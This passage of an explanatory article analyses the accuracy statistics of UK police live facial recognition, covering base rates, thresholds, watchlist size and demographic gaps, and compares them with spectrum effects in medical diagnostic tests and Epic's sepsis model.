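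Even when the estimate is positive, a small error in the false positive rate can make it badly wrong. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 in a crowd is on the watchlist and the true false positive rate is 0.017%. An analyst who believes it is 0.022% will estimate 1 in 23,000, and one who believes it is 0.03% will get a negative number again. An error of that size would hardly matter in the tuberculosis survey, where infection is hundreds of times more common. It matters in facial recognition because the share of people on the watchlist is as small as the error, and a false positive rate from a test at another threshold or with another watchlist can easily be off by that much.

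### Police choose the place and the list

A clinic cannot control how many people in its country have tuberculosis, but police choose where to park the van and whom to put on the watchlist. A critic could therefore fairly object that a low base rate comes from police decisions and does not excuse poor results.

The 2026 deployments largely bear this out. On 17 July the Metropolitan Police had 25 alerts from 28,555 faces in Brixton, or one in about 1,100. On 6 August, in Leicester Square, it had one alert from 28,189 faces. The watchlists were almost the same length, at 18,347 and 18,121 names. The alert rate also depends on who happens to walk by on the day, since four weeks before the August deployment the force had nine alerts from 31,394 faces at another spot in Leicester Square.

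The railway force found nobody, even though it tried to choose its stations well. Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, says police used intelligence and crime data to pick its stations. Under the force's policy, officers consider whether people on the watchlist live near a station or have offended there. Fraser Sampson, a specialist in biometrics and surveillance cameras, argued that the place, the time of day, the watchlist and the chance of particular people being there all have to be right. He made these comments to The Guardian, and the Russian newspaper Российская газета summarised them in *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026).

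The Metropolitan Police's 99.5% precision reflects its targeting and the breadth of its watchlist as well as the quality of the software. A force could raise its precision without changing the software by listing thousands more local people, including some whom it only wants to check on. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, quoted by the BBC, complained that most people the Metropolitan Police flagged were not wanted for arrest, and the force's 962 arrests were only 46% of its 2,077 alerts. Many of the other alerts were correct matches to people listed for other reasons, such as checks that they were obeying a court order, so the base rate of listed people was higher than that of people whom officers could arrest.

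The railway force kept its list narrow because its policy limits the list to what the policing purpose requires. Adding people wanted by other forces would probably have produced some correct alerts, but it would also have meant scanning commuters for a wider range of offences than the force had told them about. Searching only for serious offenders can lead to a low share of correct alerts.

Once police have chosen the place and the watchlist, the number of listed people who walk past that day is fixed, and Bayes' rule applies. At a false positive rate of 0.0003%, scanning half a million faces should produce one or two false alerts wherever the cameras stand. The railway pilot's 0% precision rests on a single alert, so it is almost no evidence about the software. Two or three correct alerts would have raised the precision to well over half. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial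 Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* gives November 2026 as the end of the extended trial. For the commander who must then decide what to do, the number of people each force found is a more useful comparison than precision. The Metropolitan Police averaged about ten alerts per deployment in 2026, nearly all correct, while the railway force had found nobody in 18 deployments.

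## What do the threshold and the watchlist size change?

Sensitivity and the false positive rate are inputs to Bayes' rule, but police partly choose both when they set the threshold and compile the watchlist. Raising the threshold modestly can remove 90% of false alerts, and so can cutting the watchlist to a tenth of its length.

### Misses against false alerts

Two pictures of the same person usually get a high similarity score and pictures of two strangers usually get a low one, but the ranges overlap. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, a study for the National Physical Laboratory, Mansfield (2023) tested the NEC algorithm used by police in London and South Wales and found an overlap even with good still photographs. Apart from a pair of identical twins, the highest score for two different people was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, the right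 person scored lower than that, so no threshold could have accepted every correct match and rejected every wrong one.

Raising the threshold therefore removes false alerts and some correct ones. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve runs from a threshold so low that the system flags everybody, where both rates are 100%, to one so high that it flags nobody, where both are zero. A system that raised alerts at random would trace a straight line between these points, while a good one reaches high sensitivity when the false positive rate is still tiny. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve. To get a better curve, a force needs a better algorithm, better photographs or better conditions.

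The National Physical Laboratory published points on such a curve for Apollo 4, the Corsight algorithm that Essex Police uses, after replaying street footage of volunteers against about 180,000 custody photographs. The last two columns are the laboratory's estimates for shorter lists.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | False positive rate, 180,000 images | 18,000 images | 1,800 images |
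|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory's rule of thumb is that raising the threshold by 3.5 points halves the false positive rate. Sensitivity falls much more slowly, so the first increases avoid many false alerts for few extra misses. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras, 70 of them are on a list of 18,000, and the threshold goes up from 45 to 55. The system misses about three more of the 70 and raises about 100 fewer false alerts. Going from 55 to 60 adds two more misses and avoids only about 12 false alerts, and going from 60 to 63 adds two or three more misses and avoids at most five false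 alerts. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a wanted person compared with stopping an innocent one, which the curve doesn't measure.

The right-hand side of the table rests on very few events. All seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three of the 401 volunteers, so a different group of volunteers could easily have produced two or twenty. There were no false alerts at threshold 63, but with only about 4,000 walks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.075% for the full list, or about 1 in 13,000 for a list of 18,000.

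### Why a longer list brings more false alerts

Suppose a comparison between a passer-by and one stranger's photograph has a small probability *p* of scoring above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* photographs does so is:

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *p*, when *N* × *p* is small

At threshold 55, *p* was about 1 in 100 million for Corsight's software. Multiplying *p* by the 180,000 photographs on the watchlist gives a false alert rate of 0.17%. A list a tenth as long gives about a tenth of the false alerts. Sensitivity barely changes, because a wanted person's score against her own photograph doesn't depend on how many others are on the list. The laboratory used this rule to fill in the last two columns of the table.

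The approximation fails when the false positive rate is large. In one of the laboratory's tests of another algorithm, 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match. For a list ten times as long, the approximation would give 326%, which is impossible. For a list a tenth as long, it gives 3.3%, while the exact formula gives 3.9%.

Even at low rates, the rule wrongly assumes that false matches fall evenly across people and photographs. In Mansfield's still-image searches, one volunteer's photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could find no reason for it. Someone whose face matches five photographs on a long list has a 41% chance of matching at least one in a randomly chosen tenth of it, whereas the rule predicts 10%. Shortening a list therefore protects such people less than others.

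Which photographs are on the list also affects the number of false alerts. The test lists had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, whereas a real list reflects whom police are looking for. Poor-quality photographs match strangers more often. Essex Police blamed them for all four false alerts it had recorded, and had its supplier adjust the system to reject such images. A list of 1,800 carelessly chosen photographs could easily produce more false alerts than the table shows.

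### Figures quoted without their settings

On the same web page, Essex Police puts the chance of a false alert below 0.2% and equates this with under one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. Both figures come from the threshold 55 row of the laboratory's table. The 0.2% is the rate for a watchlist of 180,000 images, rounded up, and 1 in 57,000, or 0.0018%, is the rate for 1,800 images. Someone who remembers only the percentage will think false alerts are about 100 times as common as the force means to say.

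The smaller rate is roughly right for Essex, whose recent lists held between 1,872 and 2,645 people. At 2,300 names, the rule gives about 1 in 45,000. The force itself reports four false alerts from 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", a rate of up to 1 in 27,000. But the 16 deployments itemised on the page add up to about 281,000 faces, with no false alerts, so the 108,000 is probably out of date or counts something else. If the total is at least 281,000, four false alerts are at most 1 in 70,000. Whether the claim of 1 in 57,000 holds therefore depends on which total is right.

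Two figures can also match by accident. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that Corsight's software had a sensitivity of 89% and a false positive rate of 0.017%, in a test that used the same method and dataset as an earlier test of NEC's software. Mansfield's headline figures for NEC were also 89% and 0.017%, but the NEC rate was for a watchlist of 10,000 and the Corsight rate was for one of 18,000. With a watchlist of 18,000, NEC's rate would be about 0.030%. Even that difference is weak evidence that Corsight's software is better, because it comes from 12 false alerts for NEC and seven for Corsight. At looser thresholds the two performed about the same. NEC had 94% sensitivity with a false positive rate of 1.15%, and Corsight had 93.8% with 1.20%.

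NEC's 89% also depended on another setting, rarely reported with it, that controls whether the software compares a blurred or half-turned face at all. With NEC's default setting, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.60 was 85%. When Mansfield relaxed the setting, sensitivity rose to 89% and the number of false alerts rose from ten to twelve.

The Metropolitan Police now uses a threshold of 0.64. At that threshold, with the default rules, the test found a sensitivity of 79%. The 89% that people often quote alongside London's very low false alert rate comes from a different setting. The Metropolitan Police log for 6 January to 16 October 2026 adds up to about 2,860 correct alerts, 17 false ones and 4.6 million faces. If the force still uses the software Mansfield tested, and 79% holds in the street, about 760 people on the watchlist passed without an alert. At 0.60, the system would have caught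 roughly 220 of them. At the laboratory's rates, it would also have raised about 1,200 false alerts, but false alert rates in the street have been so much lower that the real number might have been a few hundred or less. Missing those 220 people to avoid the extra false alerts could be sensible, but the public can't judge that from the false alert rate alone.

In its equality assessment, Essex Police promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" on the grounds that false alerts would then fall evenly across demographic groups. Computer Weekly reported that campaigners had pointed out the figure came from the test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) called the evidence shaky.

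The campaigners were right, because each company's scores have their own scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the German company Cognitec's software, warns in a footnote that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. In tests with similar still photographs, NEC's software returned no false matches at 0.66, apart from the twins, while Cognitec's returned a false match in almost a third of searches at 0.70. Essex has used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale since August 2024. The laboratory later judged that setting equitable, but the force had no test of its own software to support the choice when it started.

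The Home Office table for the port of Holyhead and other sites, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), avoids most of this confusion by listing the threshold and the number of people on the watchlist in the same row as each result.

### Group differences that come and go

A police summary of Mansfield's test, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), says there are settings at which the algorithm shows no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. That is true, but the summary doesn't name the settings. These were the results with the default detection rules and a list of 178,000 images:

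| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks and white volunteers 45%. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance in results between the groups at a threshold of 0.56 but not at 0.60, and he recommended using 0.60 or higher.

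A gap can vanish from a table like this because the software has stopped making mistakes, or because it makes too few for a statistical test to detect the pattern. The second explanation is probably the right one at 0.60. If six people were drawn at random from the volunteers, the chance that none would be white is about 3%. This is only a hint that the imbalance persisted, because the calculation tests the most striking feature of the data, chosen after the fact. A higher threshold certainly makes false matches rarer for everyone, including the group that suffers most of them.

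London's street figures leave the same doubt. Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC. The force said this was a very small sample and the imbalance was not statistically significant. That depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If 40% of them were Black, eight or more of the ten people wrongly flagged would be Black by chance only about 1% of the time. The force's claim holds only if at least about half of the people scanned were Black.

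Whether a gap between groups matters can also depend on the size of the watchlist. For a list of 10,000 people with the ethnic and gender mix of London arrests, Mansfield estimated that at a threshold of 0.56 Black women would set off a false alert about once in 920 passes and white women less than once in 10,000. For a list of 1,000 modelled on South Wales arrests, every group's rate was below 1 in 30,000. The Corsight software likewise met the laboratory's fairness criteria at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 1,800 images but failed them with 18,000.

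In the Cognitec test, the imbalance moved from one kind of mistake to the other. Police use this software to search the Police National Database for the person in a still image. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 99.91% of searches, but it would have returned a wrong person in every search for someone who wasn't in the database. The laboratory then tried a series of thresholds.

| | All | Asian | Black | White |
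|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at 0.80 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| False positive rate at 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate at 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sensitivity at 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity at 0.90 | 91.9% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people returned a false match more than 100 times as often as searches for white people, and the rate for Black women was 9.9%. At 0.90 nobody was falsely matched, but there was now a statistically significant difference in sensitivity, with the software missing 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people. So one reviewer could correctly report severe bias in false matches at 0.80, and another could correctly report none at 0.90.

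A false match in this kind of search puts a person from the database on a list of candidates for officers to check, rather than leading straight to a stop in the street. The person at risk is therefore someone already on file. The laboratory found that the mix of people police search for can affect who ends up on such lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

### What changed in London after 2020

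At Oxford Circus in February 2020, seven of the eight alerts were false, or 87.5%. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports a share of 0.56% for 2025. The early figure comes from a single deployment, but the share also fell at the Notting Hill Carnival, from 95 of 96 alerts in 2017 to two of 98 in 2025, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

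The software worked about as well in 2020 as the force had said it would. A spokesperson had told The Independent that tests indicated a 0.1% chance of a false alert for each passer-by not on the list. At that rate, 8,600 faces would produce about nine false alerts.

The counts let us separate the fall into two parts. False alerts fell more than 200-fold, from one in about 1,200 faces at Oxford Circus to one in about 270,000 in 2026. Correct alerts rose fivefold, from one in 8,600 faces to about one in 1,600, although the earlier rate is based on a single alert. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alerts, and some came from having more listed people in the crowd.

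Longer watchlists can't explain the drop in false alerts. In January 2020 the force planned lists of up to 2,500 people (Thompson, 2020, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*). By January 2022 one list held 9,756 (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition in surveillance keeps growing but so do doubts*), and in 2026 most held 17,000 to 18,500. By the scaling rule, a list seven times as long should produce seven times as many false alerts. It also produces seven times as many correct ones if the added people are as likely to walk past as those already on it, so the share of alerts that are false stays the same. A longer list raises precision only if the added people are more likely to walk past or have better photographs. That casts doubt on the force's 2020 evaluation, which credited longer lists with much of the improvement during the trials.

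A better algorithm is a more plausible explanation. Mansfield compared his results with those reported for earlier versions of the NEC software, which had a sensitivity of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 0.1% on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. His own false positive rate was 0.017% on a list of 10,000. On a list that size, the old rate would have been 0.25% to 0.5%, so the improvement was 15-fold to 30-fold, rather than the sixfold difference between the reported rates. South Wales Police, whose alerts at the 2017 football final were mostly false, had no incorrect alerts in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. But the force had changed its photographs and settings as well as its algorithm.

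The higher threshold must have helped too. If the trend in Mansfield's table continues, false alerts should fall about sevenfold as the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and about 20-fold as it rises from 0.58 to 0.64. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that officers had previously used a setting at which tests showed bias against Black people, which suggests the threshold was below 0.60 in at least some deployments.

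Together, the new algorithm and the higher threshold might have cut false alerts per comparison between 100-fold and 600-fold. The observed fall was about 1,600-fold if the Oxford Circus list had 2,500 names, and about 530-fold if it had 7,500. The two causes could account for nearly all of the fall or leave much of it unexplained. The rest might come from better photographs, better cameras, the way police classify alerts, or luck in 2020. The estimate for the algorithm may also include some of the threshold's effect, because the older software's results may come from a different threshold setting.

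The 2026 log isn't enough to narrow this down. It gives the threshold and watchlist size for every deployment, but not the algorithm version or photograph quality. The threshold was also always 0.64, so its effect can't be estimated from the log. The laboratory could separate the causes by running an old and a new version of the NEC software on its saved 2022 footage, with the same watchlist and a range of thresholds. It has already used that footage to test Corsight's software.

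## Does accuracy change with the people tested?

Applying a sensitivity of 89%, measured on volunteers in London, to wanted people on a railway concourse assumes that sensitivity is a fixed property of the software. Medical students learn a similar rule about blood tests and scans. In a typical version, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) write in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) are stable features of a test, and that only the predictive values, such as precision, change with the base rate.

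Monaghan and colleagues use the example of PSA density, which is the blood level of a prostate cancer marker divided by the size of the prostate. Among 2,162 men who had a biopsy, the test flagged 489 of the 499 with significant cancer (98%) and wrongly flagged 1,400 of the other 1,663 (84%). They then imagine another 2,162 men, of whom only 10, or as many as 1,000, have significant cancer. They see no reason to expect either percentage to change.

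Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so doubling their number doesn't change it as long as the added people are just as easy to detect. A home pregnancy test, for instance, misses more pregnancies in the first two weeks after conception. Its sensitivity will be the same in a town with many pregnancies as in a town with few if the same share of pregnant women test that early. If women in one town test sooner, sensitivity will be lower there, even though the test is the same.

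*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) traces the belief that sensitivity is fixed to Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, who brought Bayesian reasoning into medical diagnosis in 1959. The paper argues that defining sensitivity as "the share of people with the disease who test positive" is incomplete until someone specifies which people. In one study it cites, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a sensitivity of 64% in men and 30% in women, although the figure for women came from only 37 patients.

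### From a warning in 1978 to 416 studies

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test will seem more accurate than it is unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both at first but later lost faith in them.

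Their paper gave rise to the term "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because most of the variation comes from real differences between groups of patients. They cite a 2013 comparison of 23 meta-analyses, each pooling at least ten studies of one test. The comparison covered 416 studies and left out any that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, since researchers set the base rate in such studies.

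In eight of the 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with the base rate. In all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern overall. Some changes were large. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lung, the fitted sensitivity was 69% and the fitted specificity 97% where a quarter of the patients had clots. Where 82% had them, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 58%.

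This doesn't show that the base rate itself changes a test's accuracy. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, treat a difference in base rate as a sign that the patients or the study design also differ.

Usher-Smith and colleagues used simulations to show how accuracy can change with the people tested. They defined a disease as a true value above a cutoff, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, and added measurement error. People far from the cutoff nearly always get the right result, while people close to it often get the wrong one, so accuracy depends on how many people are close. When they moved the population's average up or down, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points. When they kept the share of ill people at 20% but split the population into clearly ill and clearly well groups, sensitivity rose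 from 85% to 98% and specificity from 95% to 99%.

### Two clinics with the same test

As an invented example, suppose a blood test detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. It gives a false alarm to 30% of people who instead have a different illness that raises the same marker, and to 5% of everyone else without the disease. A hospital clinic and a general practice each test 1,100 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

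| | Hospital clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases detected | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| Mild cases detected | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 67% |
| False alarms, similar illness | 150 of 500 | 30 of 100 |
| False alarms, everyone else | 25 of 500 | 45 of 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The test and the base rate are the same in both places. A manufacturer who quotes the hospital's 88% is correct, and so is a family doctor who complains that the test misses a third of her patients who have the disease. If both clinics had reported severe and mild cases separately, their figures would have matched.

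### Why the figures move

**Easy and hard cases.** In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared how often pathologists detected *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in two groups of people with indigestion. The pathologists examined biopsies from 106 Portuguese shipyard workers and 102 outpatients in Mozambique under the microscope. Among people infected according to a DNA test, which served as the reference standard, they found the bacterium in 100 of 104 in Portugal (96%) and 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66%).

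The same pathologists examined both sets of samples, and the infection was about equally common in both groups. Lunet and colleagues thought sensitivity was lower in Mozambique probably because patients there carried fewer bacteria. Among people positive on both tests, 21% of the Mozambicans had a mild infection, compared with 5% of the Portuguese. The laboratories prepared the DNA samples differently, but if that made them miss infections in Mozambique, the true sensitivity there would probably be even lower.

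This kind of difference in accuracy can make a correction for the base rate wrong. The microscope showed infection in 64% of the Mozambicans, while the DNA test found it in 93%. A simplified Rogan-Gladen correction, which divides the microscope's figure by its sensitivity in the Portuguese, would raise the estimate only to 66%.

Heart failure raises the level of a hormone called BNP, but so do kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs. In a study of emergency patients who were short of breath, a BNP test for heart failure had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 24%. Doctors were unsure of the diagnosis, and so most needed the test, in only about a quarter of those patients. In several studies of patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, sensitivity was similar, at 88%, but the false positive rate was 45%.

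People who interpret tests may shift their own threshold for calling a result abnormal. Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, analysed 967 x-rays that junior doctors had read in a British emergency department. Radiographers had already put a red dot on the ones they thought abnormal. A radiologist later judged 77% of the dotted x-rays and 13% of the others to be abnormal.

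| | Red dot | No red dot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the junior doctors | 95.8% | 78.3% |
| Specificity of the junior doctors | 56.0% | 92.3% |

Willis concluded that the doctors had probably moved along a single ROC curve, calling more x-rays abnormal when they saw a dot. The diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well they told normal from abnormal x-rays, was almost the same in both groups (37 and 36). But the 95% interval for the dotted group ran from 4 to 101, so the doctors could have been much worse at reading those x-rays. A radiographer had also already mistaken the normal x-rays in that group for abnormal ones, so specificity may have fallen partly because those x-rays looked abnormal.

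Police operators who review facial recognition alerts are readers too. An operator who knows that nearly all alerts are correct may accept a doubtful match that she would have rejected during the early London trials. That would change the combined error rate of the software and operator, even with the same software.

**Errors in the reference standard.** *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, judged against a reference that is itself right 90% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, the classifier's apparent accuracy depends on the base rate:

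| Base rate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 79% |
| 30% | 68% | 77% |
| 70% | 77% | 68% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% |

When the disease is rare, many of the people the reference test labels ill are actually healthy, so the classifier seems to miss cases when it correctly labels them healthy, and its measured sensitivity falls. When the disease is common, many of the people the reference test labels healthy are actually ill, which lowers the classifier's measured specificity. If the reference test and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes, the classifier can look better than it is.

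### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American electronic health record company, sells a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually report its accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on which score triggers an alert, and it doesn't change if the only difference is how common sepsis is.

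Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their own patients and reported 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies, including a 2023 study in which Lyons tested the model at nine hospitals. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 across 922,754 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

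Differences between patients can't fully explain this gap. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model may have performed worse because it used antibiotics as a predictor and a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so if a model uses the order, its predictions partly reflect her judgement.

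Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own past patients, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
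| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model did best in the two systems where a typical visit lasted about five hours. Many of those patients were probably not very ill, which makes them easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Four sites are too few to be sure, and local training means each site had a slightly different model. The first version allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same formula everywhere, and its AUROC on these same patients still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

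*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares groups of patients within one Massachusetts hospital system. The model's second version ran silently on 198,494 visits, so its scores could not influence treatment. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. In two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. These visits raised the overall figure because few of those patients had sepsis and most were easy to rank.

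The model also did worse on patients whom nurses had judged more urgent. Its AUROC was 0.95 for the less urgent group, though that group had only 30 sepsis cases, and 0.74 for patients who needed immediate care. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 with the definition used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 with two other standard definitions. Different patients count as cases under each definition, which changes both the reference standard and the mix of easy and hard cases.

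### Volunteers and wanted people

Some people are much harder for facial recognition to match than others, even though there is no equivalent of mild disease, since a passer-by either is the person on the watchlist or isn't. The volunteers in a seeded test may be easier to match than the people police want to find.

The volunteers in the London footage had instructions to walk through the zone of recognition, but someone avoiding arrest may keep his head down. Suppose the software flags 89% of listed people who walk normally and 30% of those who hide their faces. If one listed person in five hides, sensitivity falls to 77%, and if half do, it falls to about 60%. Sensitivity covers only people who pass the camera, so those who see the van and turn down another street don't count. A force could therefore report high sensitivity while the people it most wants to find avoid its cameras.

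Photographs affect measured accuracy in the same way. Testers can photograph volunteers in good light shortly before a test, whereas a police photograph may be several years old. Western Australia Police Force gave the age of photographs as one reason it expected misses. Essex Police had its supplier reject poor images after false alerts. That is sensible, but it can raise measured sensitivity because the system no longer looks for some of the people it would have missed.

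The ethnic mix of the people tested can change both error rates. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's software, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.90 was highest for Asian people and lowest for Black people. At those rates, if 60% of the people searched for were Black, 30% white and 10% Asian, overall sensitivity would be 89.3%. Swapping the Black and Asian shares would raise it to 94.8%.

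The false positive rate can change more with the people tested. Based on the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80, 1.0% of searches would return a false match if 80% of the people searched for were white and the rest were evenly split between Black and Asian people. If only 20% were white, the rate would be 3.8%. These figures come from still photographs, so they show the size of the effect but don't predict the rates on a street. Age could have a similar effect, especially if a test used mostly young adults and the watchlist included children or older people.

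Police cannot count the suspects they miss in live operations, so when two seeded tests disagree, as the two tests of the Essex system did, the choice of volunteers and photographs matters.

### Real variation and badly chosen samples

Lunet and colleagues found a spectrum effect in the strict sense. The test worked less well in Mozambique because the patients were different, and a better study would have found the same thing. Spectrum bias, by contrast, comes from a sample that doesn't represent the people who will take the test.

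Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the bias with a hypothetical family doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general population, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the first report's figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct, and the second's imply 50%. Using Bayes' rule with the right base rate doesn't remove the difference, because the first report measured sensitivity and specificity in people unlike the doctor's patients.

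Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that studies comparing severe cases with healthy people gave the highest accuracy estimates of any design they examined. The uncertainty was wide, so their data don't establish how much such studies exaggerate accuracy. A seeded test that uses cooperative volunteers and new photographs may be correct for those volunteers, but it has the same weakness if police present its result as the share of wanted people their cameras catch.

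### Is sensitivity stable enough to use?

Monaghan and colleagues accept that study design and population can indirectly affect sensitivity and specificity, but say that doctors should treat them as stable "for all intents and purposes". The 2013 comparison gives this view some support, since 15 of its 23 meta-analyses showed no significant link between accuracy and the base rate.

A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest base rates to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-base-rate studies, the odds of detecting a true case were 47% higher, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 53% lower. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where the disease is rare, that would mean about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it is common.

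Critics replied in a letter, *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence in a Big Data study*, that the data mixed different tests for different conditions, and that a test needs very high specificity where a disease is rare. The analysis partly addresses this objection by comparing studies within each meta-analysis. But doctors may use stricter cutoffs for the same test where a disease is rare, which would produce the same pattern even if the patients were equally easy to diagnose.

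For live facial recognition, the answer depends on which figure is being calculated. With London's estimated base rate of 1 in 1,400 and a false positive rate of 0.0003%, precision is 99.5% if sensitivity is 89% and 99.2% if it is 50%, so using the wrong sensitivity barely changes the result. Using a false positive rate from the wrong crowd matters more, since a rate ten times higher would cut precision to about 95%.

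The number of people the system misses depends on its sensitivity. If 1,000 people on the watchlist walk past the cameras, the system misses 110 of them at a sensitivity of 89% and 500 at 50%.

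## Why did two tests of one police system find 89% and 51%?

Essex Police has two very different measurements of its system's sensitivity. The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's software flagged 89.3% of volunteers on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. A University of Cambridge report by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, found 50.7% at the same threshold, as Biometric Update reported. The force commissioned both tests, and both reports came out in March 2026.

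Essex Police's equality assessment of February 2026 reports 350 positive alerts since the force began using the system. If all of them were correct, the cameras missed about 42 people on the watchlist at the laboratory's rate and about 340 at the Cambridge rate.

### Recorded crowds and live vans

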